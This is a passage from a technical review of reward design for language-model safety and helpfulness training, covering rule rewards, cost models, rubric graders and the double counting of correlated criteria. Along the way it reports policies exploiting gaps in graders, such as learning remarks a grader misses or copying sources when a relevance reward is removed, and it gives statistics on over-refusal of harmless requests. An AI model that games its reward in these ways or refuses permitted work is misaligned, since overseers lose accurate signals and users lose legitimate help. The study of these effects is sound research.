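During reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues averaged the rule scores and added the average to the preference score. The two scores had different ranges, so they first normalised each by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. They also added small programmed rewards for valid and concise responses. If violations become rarer and the rule score varies less, dividing by the standard deviation gives each remaining violation more weight relative to the preference score.

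With 23 rules, the average hardly falls when a response breaks only one. If that rule scores 0.01 and the others score 1, the average is 0.96. When Sparrow chose among several finished candidates, the score for each was a preference term multiplied by the geometric mean of its rule scores. That mean would be 0.82 here, so a single serious violation mattered more at this stage.

In a test covering 18 of the rules, participants got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made the chatbot more popular but also more likely to break rules. Adding the rule reward and adversarial conversations reduced violations, but Sparrow still did no better than simpler versions on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect participants' well-being, and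 people comparing responses may have unknowingly picked responses that broke these rules.

Specific rules also produced more consistent labels than a general rule against harm. On the same conversations, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether any specific harm rule had been broken and 0.37 for the general rule. A model conditioned on the specific rules ranked a conversation with a violation above one without it 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Only the first model read the rule as text, so the categories may not explain the whole gain. The general rule still helped to find omissions. At least 19 of the 566 conversations in which participants probed for general harm revealed a harm that no specific rule covered.

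Labels on single responses can't capture patterns across many responses. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, yet its bias score on one test of gender stereotypes rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. On this scale, 0 is balanced and 1 means the model always favours the stereotype.

*AutoRule* (2025) uses a similar sum, but it prompts a language model to answer yes or no for each rule and adds the average of those answers to the score from an ordinary reward model.

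### Combining safety labels with comparisons

Developers can train a reward model on both labels and comparisons. Meta added a term for safe/unsafe labels to the loss of Llama 2's safety reward model. The model's accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses it caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. The label helped most in judging whether a response is acceptable at all, which can't be determined from comparisons alone. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) also describes a reward model that learns from preferences, with grades of single responses as an additional constraint.

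Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built safety labels into a separate model. Annotators checked each response against the 14 BeaverTails categories, but the researchers reduced the result to safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on comparisons of harm. The cost model's loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(C_h - C_l) - \log \sigma(s_h C_h) - \log \sigma(s_l C_l)$$

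where $C_h$ and $C_l$ are the costs of the more harmful and less harmful response, and each $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model which response is worse. The other two place unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. A cost of 2 adds a loss of 0.13 if the response is unsafe but 2.13 if it is safe.

Zero therefore has the same meaning for every prompt, unlike the scores of a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons alone. The cost model can also give two unsafe responses different costs, whereas a safe/unsafe label would be the same for both. But the cost doesn't indicate which of the 14 categories applied, so a developer can't use it to be stricter about violence than about controversial opinions.

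Dai and colleagues trained the policy to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost, plus an adjustable constant $d$, at or below zero. In practice, each response received approximately

$$R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)$$

The weight $\lambda$ rose when the policy was too harmful on average and fell when it was safe enough. With a fixed weight, the policy would keep earning reward for becoming safer even if its responses were already safe, which might make it less helpful. But a policy can meet the limit on average and still give seriously harmful responses. For example, if $d$ is zero, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 meet the limit, because their average cost is −0.1.

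Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of responses from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. In comparisons, they also preferred the final model for helpfulness. The rounds included new adversarial prompts as well as new labels, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the cost model alone.

Experiments on the first round come closer to isolating it:

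- With one overall preference in place of separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, the policy became more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 61.65% of the overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.
- With a fixed weight on the cost, none of the seven values that the researchers tried matched the adjustable weight.
- With the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, the policy improved much less on harmlessness than with the cost model.

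The last comparison is the most relevant to category labels, because it suggests that a safe/unsafe label works better with a ranking of harm than alone. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and all of them started from one small model, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

Later methods mostly changed the limit on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also trains a reward model on helpfulness labels and a cost model on harmfulness labels, but requires the policy to meet the safety limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which constrains the distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harm while the model is writing, without retraining it. The data is also still used, for example in *You Only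 Judge Once* (2026), which trains a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, the successor to BeaverTails, to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

### Marking errors in the text

Even a correct label for a whole response doesn't locate the fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark errors in answers to factual questions. They used three categories:

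| Error category | Unit that the reward model judges |
|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence |
| Incomplete information | Whole answer |

Marked passages in the first two categories couldn't overlap, and annotators checked a passage for factual errors only if it had no relevance error. An irrelevant, false sentence was therefore labelled only as irrelevant. When training the factual model, Wu and colleagues left sentences with a relevance error but no factual label out of the loss, because nobody had checked whether they were true.

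They trained one reward model per category. The relevance and factual models gave +1 to a unit without an error and −1 to one with an error. The completeness model learned from comparisons and gave one score at the end. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the total was

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \sum_j R_k(x,y,j)$$

where $j$ counts the units for category $k$. The policy received each part of the reward at the end of the unit it concerned. For the barking response, the factual penalty would arrive right after the claim about nuisance law, while the log of the barking would keep its credit. The remark about selfishness would have no category of its own.

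Wu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary preference training on T5-large, a small model from before the chatbot era. Each kind of annotation took about six minutes per question. Preference training reduced factual errors but produced more irrelevant or repetitive text than the starting model. Category training reduced factual errors further without that increase. On completeness, human judges preferred the answers from category training in 19.5% of cases and those from preference training in 9.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

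For overall quality, category training won the comparison on 61 of 200 questions (30.5%) and lost on 49 (24.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce. The advantage is therefore clearer for the faults the categories cover than for overall quality.

The comparison changed two things at once, because the category rewards also contained the location of each error. A second experiment, on toxic language, had only one category and used the same classifier for whole texts and single sentences. The toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per text, and to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. So location alone can make a large difference, and may account for part of the gain on factual questions.

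Separate reward models also exposed conflicts between categories. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the policy copied long passages from its sources. The average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, the units in which the model writes text, and the completeness score rose sharply. Removing the factual model made answers more direct but less accurate. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer from 75 to 110 tokens and made answers more complete and factual but less relevant.

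## Using category judgments directly as the reward

Instead of training a reward model for the categories, a developer can have a grader judge each response during the policy's training. Mu and colleagues built OpenAI's rule-based rewards this way in 2024. They worried that in the usual method, detailed instructions lose precision when annotators turn them into comparisons and a reward model learns from those comparisons. In their system, an ordinary reward model scores each response for helpfulness, and the grader's judgments raise or lower that score.

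### From the request to the propositions

The content policy in the experiment covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each category of request has one of three response types. A request for criminal advice, such as how to poison the neighbour's dog, calls for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who expresses a wish to die should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help, but declines to describe methods. The third type, compliance, applies to ordinary requests and to harmless ones near the boundary, such as classifying a hateful text.

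The grader then judges the response against a list of 15 propositions for hard refusals, 18 for soft refusals and 13 for compliance. For each proposition, it reads a description of the policy with a few examples and answers "yes" or "no". The reward uses the probability that the grader assigns to "yes", so an uncertain "yes" counts for less than a confident one. In OpenAI's GPT-4 rubric from the year before, the grader chose one of 18 combined options. Mu and colleagues observed that language models answer single, specific questions more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy.

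A proposition can play a different part depending on the response type:

| Proposition | When the model should refuse outright | When it should comply |
|---|---|---|
| Short apology | Required | Separate feature only |
| Statement of inability to comply | Required | Separate feature only |
| Content beyond a brief refusal | Must be absent | Not used |
| Reference to a policy, law or ethical code | Undesired | Undesired |
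| Judgmental language | Unacceptable | Separate feature only |
| Insulting language | Unacceptable | Not used |
| Complete and accurate answer | Unacceptable | Desired |
| Disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed |

The model should answer the barking question, so the right-hand column applies. The grader would not be asked about insults, and the remark about selfishness would affect the rule-based part of the reward only through the separate weight on "judgmental language".

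### Five classes from "ideal" to "disallowed"

The propositions feed into five classes, which are the same for all three response types. The grader never picks a class. For each class $c$, the method multiplies the probabilities of the propositions attached to it, then divides by the sum of the five products:

$$\phi_c = \frac{\prod_{j \in S_c} p_j}{\sum_{c'} \prod_{j \in S_{c'}} p_j}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of propositions attached to class $c$, and $p_j$ is the probability that proposition $j$ has the value that class $c$ requires, which is "no" for a fault that must be absent. The division matters because the product shrinks as propositions are added. If a class depends on ten propositions and the grader is 95% sure of each, the product is 0.60.

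Suppose a response to the request about poison apologises and declines "for legal reasons", and the grader is unsure whether those words refer to a law. If the five products are 0.48, 0.24, 0.04, 0 and 0.04, they sum to 0.80, and the class probabilities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0 and 0.05. In one version of the method, Mu and colleagues set a weight for each class by hand, which makes the reward easy to calculate:

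| Class | Meaning | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Desired behaviour | 0.6 | 1 | 0.600 |
| Minimum acceptable style | Desired behaviour with flaws of style | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.100 |
| Unacceptable | Undesired behaviour, but logical and without disallowed content | 0.05 | −1/3 | −0.017 |
| Illogical | Doesn't follow from the conversation | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Disallowed | Disallowed content somewhere in the response | 0.05 | −1 | −0.050 |
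| Total | | 1 | | 0.633 |

The class probabilities must sum to one, as they would under softmax. This does little harm where the definitions exclude each other, and the first three definitions all rule out disallowed content. But an illogical response with disallowed content fits two definitions. If each of those two classes had a probability of 50%, the hand-set weights would give the response a reward of −0.67, which is higher than the −1 for a coherent response with the same disallowed content.

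### Fitting the weights

In the main version, the reward has a weight for each proposition as well as for each class, and the weighted sum is added to the helpfulness score $R_{\text{rm}}$:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The number of features $N$ is 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. To find the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, they might ask for one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, such as a judgmental remark, and one response with the disallowed content. They had chosen the faults themselves, so they knew the ranking without asking annotators. They then chose weights that make this loss small:

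$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

$D$ contains the pairs in which $y_a$ ranks above $y_b$. This is a hinge loss, so unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it falls to zero once the better response scores one point higher than the other.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives the perfect refusal 0.2 and instructions for poisoning the dog 1.5. Without the rules, the loss for this pair is 2.3, so the rules must score the refusal 2.3 points higher than the instructions to bring the loss to zero. The hand-set weights can separate two responses by at most 2 points, which would put the refusal ahead by only 0.7. Fitted weights can grow until they outweigh the helpfulness model, or stay small if that model already ranks the responses correctly. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about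 300 prompts per response type were enough.

### How accurate the grader has to be

Researchers at OpenAI labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts. They tested graders of four sizes on these labels, and also measured how often the total reward put a faulty response above the ideal one:

| Grader | Mean accuracy on propositions | Wrong rankings, hard refusal | Wrong rankings, soft refusal | Wrong rankings, compliance |
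|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The large grader was comparable in size to GPT-4. The smallest was less accurate than random guessing, and judged "insulting language" correctly only 2% of the time, probably because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. Its rankings of hard refusals were still mostly right. One likely reason is that the fit uses probabilities, so a grader that gives the wrong answer can still help if it assigns "yes" a slightly higher probability for insulting responses than for polite ones.

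Accuracy on a single proposition did not always rise with the grader's size. For "inability to comply", it rose from 5.6% to 94.4%, fell to 29.1%, then rose to 98.3%. A developer who replaces the grader therefore has to retest every proposition, even if the new model is stronger overall. The large grader was least accurate on whether an answer was complete and accurate (82.9%), which takes knowledge of the subject, and most accurate on threats (99.6%). It reached 91.2% on judgmental language and 99.2% on insults. These figures may be somewhat high for new responses, because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same 518 responses.

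Grader size also affected the trained policies. Larger graders led to fewer over-refusals, while safety stayed about the same.

### Results against human safety data

Mu and colleagues compared the rules with two alternatives. The first was training for helpfulness only. In the second, annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The researchers trained the reward model on the resulting comparisons, after a first run failed and they repaired the data. Researchers on the team then judged the finished models, without knowing which was which, on 283 requests that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it. The last column comes from a separate test in which the moderation model Llama Guard 2 judged responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

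| Training | No disallowed content | No over-refusal | F1 | Safe on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

The rules avoided most of the over-refusals that came with human safety data, but let slightly more disallowed content through. Which policy is better depends on how a developer weighs these two errors, and F1 weighs them equally. Training for helpfulness alone scored nearly as well on F1, but only because four fifths of the requests were harmless. On the unsafe prompts, it scored about ten points lower than the rules.

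The policy trained on human data refused only 4.5% of 198 harmless prompts from XSTest, a public test of over-refusal. The human evaluation also included XSTest prompts, so most of the over-refusals in that evaluation were probably responses to real users' requests that the moderation model had flagged and the researchers then judged harmless.

The detailed results for medium-sized policies are in an appendix, where two column headings appear to be swapped. As printed, the policy trained on human data avoids over-refusal in 99.3% of cases and disallowed content in 75.3%. The automatic evaluation of the large policies shows the opposite pattern, with 84.4% for avoiding over-refusal and 99.0% for avoiding disallowed content, and the discussion of the medium-sized policies also describes that pattern. Exchanging the headings would make the table consistent with the large-policy results and most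 of the text. The exception is a policy trained on outdated safety data, which is described as over-refusing often. That description matches the headings as printed, so either the policy's figures or the sentence about it must contain a separate mistake.

With the headings exchanged, fitted and hand-set weights compare as follows:

| Weights | No disallowed content | No over-refusal | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
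|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set, multiplied by 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |

Hand-set weights produced safer policies that refused too often. The differences in F1 are about as large as the uncertainty of one measurement (0.8 to 0.9 points), so fitting the weights mainly shifted the balance towards answering. The scale of the weights mattered far more for style. The original hand-set weights put an ideal refusal only two thirds of a point above one with stylistic flaws, and the helpfulness score can easily vary by more than that. Multiplying the weights by ten widens the gap to 6.7 points. Hand-set weights also apply only to classes, so they can't penalise judgmental language on a question the model should answer.

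### What the experiment leaves open

The policies trained on rules and on human data differed in more than the rubric. Annotators gave a single overall rating from 1 to 7, while the grader judged separate propositions. The annotators' ratings were used to train a reward model, and the model-written responses served as additional training examples. The result therefore can't establish whether separate propositions, a language model as judge or the direct reward reduced the over-refusals. Someone could test this by having annotators judge the propositions, or by asking the grader for a single overall rating.

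In a further run, Mu and colleagues kept the human data and the reward model trained on it, and added the rules. Over-refusals in the medium-sized policy fell by about 16 percentage points, while the share of responses without disallowed content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. Rules can therefore correct a reward model that has learned to be too cautious, but this run still introduced the propositions and the grader together, so their effects can't be separated.

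The automatic evaluation used the same propositions as the reward, but on new prompts and with yes/no verdicts instead of weighted probabilities. If the grader misses a kind of judgmental remark, the policy can learn to make such remarks, and the evaluation will miss them too. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their human evaluation and Llama Guard 2 support the main findings on safety and over-refusal, but only the propositions support the findings on refusal style.

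Refusals are also unusually easy to describe in rules. A grader can check whether a refusal contains a one-sentence apology, but there is no comparable list of checks for a good essay. Mu and colleagues suggest using rules for faults that are easy to detect, such as slang, and leaving qualities like coherence to a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Later safety rewards

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a simpler reward based on fixed labels. Qwen3Guard is a moderation model that labels a response as safe, controversial or unsafe, and also detects refusals. In a first version, the policy, Qwen3-4B, received 1 if its reasoning and its answer were both safe, and 0 otherwise. In the second, the labels put a ceiling on a helpfulness score $h$:

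$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The categories have an order of precedence, so a refusal that is also unsafe counts as unsafe. In OpenAI's sum, a very helpful response can make up for a penalty, but here an unsafe answer scores no higher than −10, however helpful it is.

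| Qwen3-4B without visible reasoning | Refusals | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Safety label only | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Ceilings on helpfulness | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, so many of the refusals were justified. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, that policy must also have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* avoids the circularity in OpenAI's automatic evaluation by using other models as judges. The judges disagree about the second policy, and by the stricter verdict more than one in eight of its answers were still unsafe.

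OpenAI itself has moved away from rewarding a response for being the right type. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method it used for GPT-5. One model scores the response for safety, $s$, and another for helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A severe violation makes $s$ zero, so the reward is zero however helpful the response is. A borderline response with $h = 0.8$ and $s = 0.5$ would earn 0.4, less than the 0.5 for a completely safe refusal with some useful suggestions ($h = 0.5$, $s = 1$). The helpfulness score counts constructive alternatives, whereas the 2024 rules required a hard refusal to contain only the apology and the statement of inability. A polite refusal with three useful suggestions would therefore have lost reward under the older method but would gain it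 under the newer one.

This method still uses fixed categories, but applies them to the request. Every safety prompt belongs to a category such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and the safety model judges the response against the specification for that category. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues report that the method gave better safety than refusal training on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and similar safety on plainly malicious ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes training tasks that cover every harm category in a fixed policy. These tasks include both harmful and harmless requests, and use a judge that takes the context into account.

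### Criteria written for each prompt

Outside safety, most recent research uses rubrics written for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these with a single generic rubric by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions and testing it on 1,000 examples from the medical benchmark HealthBench. The model scored 0.290 with the generic rubric and 0.372 with the per-prompt rubrics. The language model that wrote the per-prompt rubrics had seen a reference answer, so the gap partly measures the value of that answer. The comparison is also weak evidence about faults such as insults, which look much the same in every conversation.

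The method of turning judgments into a reward mattered in this setting too. In the main experiment, Gunjal and colleagues either added up yes/no verdicts with fixed weights or showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. With the same rubrics, written by GPT-4o, the single rating led to a HealthBench score of 0.319 and the weighted sum to 0.298. The choice of weights may explain why this result seems to contradict OpenAI's preference for separate questions. OpenAI fitted its weights to known rankings, while Gunjal and colleagues used simple defaults, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one.

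Some graders can give partial credit. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the grader answer "yes", "part" or "no" to each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and divide the weighted sum by the total weight. If a criterion for the barking question were "explains how to complain to the local authority", a response that only mentions the authority would get "part". Here 0.5 means that the response meets part of the criterion, whereas in OpenAI's method it means that the grader can't decide whether the proposition is true. Scoring "part" as 0.5 assumes that two partly met criteria of equal weight are worth as much as one fully met and one missed.

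Weng and colleagues also tested what such a score leaves out by training a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards. The model's average result on two tests of instruction following and one of writing rose from 40.3 to 47.2 with the rubric score alone, to 47.8 with an added rating of the whole response, and to 49.9 with programs that check requirements such as length. They did not compare three-way with yes/no labels, so it is unclear whether the "part" label contributed anything.

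Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* software accepts yes/no criteria, ordered scales and unordered categories in one rubric. It divides the weighted sum by the total positive weight and limits the result to between 0 and 1. This limit can hide improvements. Suppose the barking response earns 3 of 4 points, then loses 3 for the insult and 2 for the false claim. Its score is 0, and would still be 0 if the false claim were corrected.

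To test graders, Rao and Callison-Burch applied the same six criteria to 100 synthetic conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, in 87% of cases. On four ordered scales, it matched the label exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases but was within one step in 85% to 93%. On length, the only criterion with unordered categories, it identified 70% of the responses labelled as too short and 14% of those labelled as too long. If a developer used these labels as a reward, the policy would rarely be penalised for responses that were too long.

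Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a policy with *Autorubric*, using 402 prompts with about seven yes/no criteria each and Gemini 3 Flash as grader, which cost about $12. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but they had picked the best of ten checkpoints on those same prompts, which inflates the gain. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023, small enough to be due to chance. Criteria for style and format improved most, while some for content and facts remained unmet.

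Only two of the 19 entries in Shan and Shao's overview of methods start from what their survey calls fixed principles, which reflects the shift towards per-prompt rubrics. This count measures research interest, and developers may use fixed criteria more often than they publish them. Shan and Shao mention that the developers of the GLM-5 model judged chat and role-play data on a set list of qualities, including instruction following, expressiveness and coherence. They also note that reports on such systems often document these practices only partly.

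## Overlapping categories and double counting in the reward

Suppose a developer scores answers to harmless questions by subtracting 0.4 for judgmental language, 0.4 for insulting language and 0.6 for a factual error, because a false statement seems worse than a rude one. "Selfish" in the barking response gets both tone labels, so the word lowers the score by 0.8, while the false claim about nuisance law lowers it by only 0.6. The policy would gain more reward from dropping the word than from correcting the claim.

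### Repairs by hand

The developer can merge the two tone categories into one that costs 0.4, charge only the larger of the two tone penalties, or charge for an insult only if the response isn't already labelled judgmental. Let $j$, $i$ and $e$ be 1 when the judgmental, insulting and factual error labels apply, and 0 otherwise. The second and third rules then give these penalties:

$$0.6e + \max(0.4j,\; 0.4i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6e + 0.4j + 0.4(1-j)\,i$$

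"Selfish" costs 0.4 under all three rules, so the false claim is again the more expensive fault. The rules give different results once the tone penalties differ. Here judgmental language costs 0.2 and an insult 0.4:

| Remark | Plain sum | Merged, at 0.4 | Maximum | Insult counts only if not judgmental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite criticism of the request | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Idiot", while granting the request | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
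| "Selfish", which gets both labels | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Under the rule in the last column, an insult receives a penalty of 0.4 on its own but 0.2 if the response also criticises the request, so the policy could lower its penalty by adding criticism. Putting the more serious category first prevents this and makes the rule equivalent to taking the maximum penalty. Merging the categories also prevents it, but gives polite criticism the same penalty as an insult.

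The maximum should cover only the overlapping categories. If the developer took the maximum over all three categories, the penalty for the barking response would be 0.6 with or without the insult.

The rules also differ when the grader returns probabilities. With the original penalties and a probability of 50% for each tone label, the maximum gives a penalty of 0.2, the conditional rule 0.3 and the plain sum 0.4. If the uncertainty is about whether "selfish" is rude at all, the two labels are either both right or both wrong, so the expected penalty is 0.2. It would be 0.3 if the two verdicts were independent.

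None of these rules distinguishes one remark with two labels from two separate remarks. A response that criticises the request in its first paragraph and calls the user an idiot in its last gets the same labels as the barking response, so its tone penalty would also be 0.4. To penalise both remarks, the developer needs to label passages instead of whole responses.

Weights fitted to known rankings, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, can correct for some of the double counting if the rankings include comparisons between rude answers and false ones. Otherwise, somebody has to find the overlapping categories. Seven categories have 21 pairs, which a person can check in an afternoon. A checklist of 20 criteria has 190 pairs, and a training set may have thousands of checklists. Most research on double counting therefore concerns per-prompt rubrics and looks for overlap in the data.

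### Discounting correlated criteria

Shen and colleagues at Meta treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two responses is better (Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*). If $w$ holds the weights of the criteria, $\mu$ how strongly each tends to favour the better response, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of their errors, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

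$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

Correlated errors increase the denominator and weaken this guarantee. In the simplest case, $m$ equally good criteria have equal weights and every pair has the same error correlation $\rho$. They are then worth as much as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

uncorrelated criteria. With a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria are worth fewer than two, and adding more never takes the total above two.

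The remedy is whitening, which converts the scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance and then weights those equally. On the original criteria, this amounts to

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Suppose the three faults in the running example are equally common, the two tone labels have a correlation of 0.8, and factual errors are unrelated to both. Whitening gives each tone label a weight of 0.75 for every 1.00 on factual errors. "Selfish" then costs about 1.5 times as much as the false claim, compared with twice as much under equal weights. Even with a correlation of 1, the ratio would be 1.4, so whitening reduces double counting without removing it.

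The formula also doesn't account for which errors the developer considers worse. When faults are uncorrelated, whitening divides each score by its standard deviation, so a fault that appears in 1% of responses would get about five times the weight of one that appears in half of them. That extra weight may be appropriate for a serious harm, but it is too much for an equally rare spelling mistake.

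Shen and colleagues tested whitening on rubrics that a language model had written for each prompt. The model split any criterion that too many sample responses met, and filters removed redundant criteria and those that favoured a weaker model's answers. Whitening therefore only had to deal with the correlation that remained. The results show how often the rubrics picked the better response:

| Judge and benchmark | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | Whitened weights |
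|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

The JudgeBench test used only 350 pairs, so GPT-4o's gain of 3.3 points comes from about 12 pairs. PPE has about 10,200 pairs of human preferences, so its gains of 2.5 and 2.7 points are more convincing. Whitening also helped when the search for criteria ran longer. When the stopping threshold was raised from 15 to 20 rejected proposals, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights.

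Policies trained with whitened weights also scored higher than those trained with equal weights. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 82.8 with whitened weights and 81.3 with equal weights. Llama 3.1-8B scored 71.1 and 68.6, respectively.

The theoretical bound uses correlations among the criteria's errors, but in practice the researchers estimate $\Sigma$ from scores without knowing which response is better. These scores also correlate when every criterion is right, because a good response tends to meet many criteria at once, and whitening discounts this agreement as if the criteria were repeating each other.

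A milder discount keeps the developer's weights in the calculation. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, compare eight responses to the same prompt in pairs under each criterion and record how often each response wins. From these win rates, they compute

$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{l \neq k} (1 - \rho_{kl})$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the win rates under criterion $k$ after rescaling, and $\rho_{kl}$ is its correlation with criterion $l$. They scale these values to add up to one and mix them with the preset weights.

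These weights can't become negative, but the discount shrinks as the rubric grows. Suppose two criteria are exact duplicates, the others are unrelated, and all have the same spread. With three criteria, the duplicates together get the same weight as the third, so the formula removes the double counting completely. With seven, they together get 1.67 times the weight of any other criterion, because the overlap lowers each duplicate's weight in only one of its six comparisons with other criteria. Mixing in the preset weights can weaken the correction further.

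Qwen3-8B averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks after training with the mixed weights and 60.24 with the preset weights alone. A variant that used the spread of the win rates but ignored correlations scored 61.46. That variant also measured spread differently, so the 1.56-point gap between it and the mixed weights isn't purely the effect of the correlation term. The same language model judged the responses during training and in the final tests, which may have inflated all of these scores.

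### When whitening reverses a reward

Whitening can also start from the developer's weights, but then it can turn a penalty into a bonus. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rewards for tool calling and maths. The method standardises each reward and replaces the weights $w$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$, where $\Sigma$ now holds the correlations. For the barking response, if the faults are again equally common and the tone labels have a correlation of 0.8, each tone penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The total penalty for "selfish" is then 0.596, just under the 0.6 for the false claim. With a correlation below 0.78, it would still be larger.

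The trouble starts when two correlated rewards have different weights. If the weights are $a > b > 0$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the lighter reward ends up with the weight

$$v_2 = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the second term grows without limit while the first stays small. The weight is negative whenever

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the smaller weight changes sign when the correlation exceeds 0.55. The same formula applies to penalties, with both signs flipped. Equal weights never reverse, so the two tone penalties of 0.4 keep their signs. But if the developer set the penalties at 0.6 for insults and 0.2 for judgmental language, any correlation above 0.6 between the two would make the method reward judgmental language.

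When Olaleye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school maths problems, a reward for using the requested format ended up discouraging it. Correctness had a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.3. The format reward counted only if the answer was correct, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 at step 10. Correct answers without the format were then encouraged most strongly. By step 500, the average format reward had fallen from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy kept rising.

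The reversal lasted because the method estimated the correlation with a moving average that updated slowly. By step 50, the correlation in new batches had dropped to about 0.41, below the threshold, but the average was very unlikely to have fallen below 0.55 before step 58. By then the policy had mostly abandoned the format.

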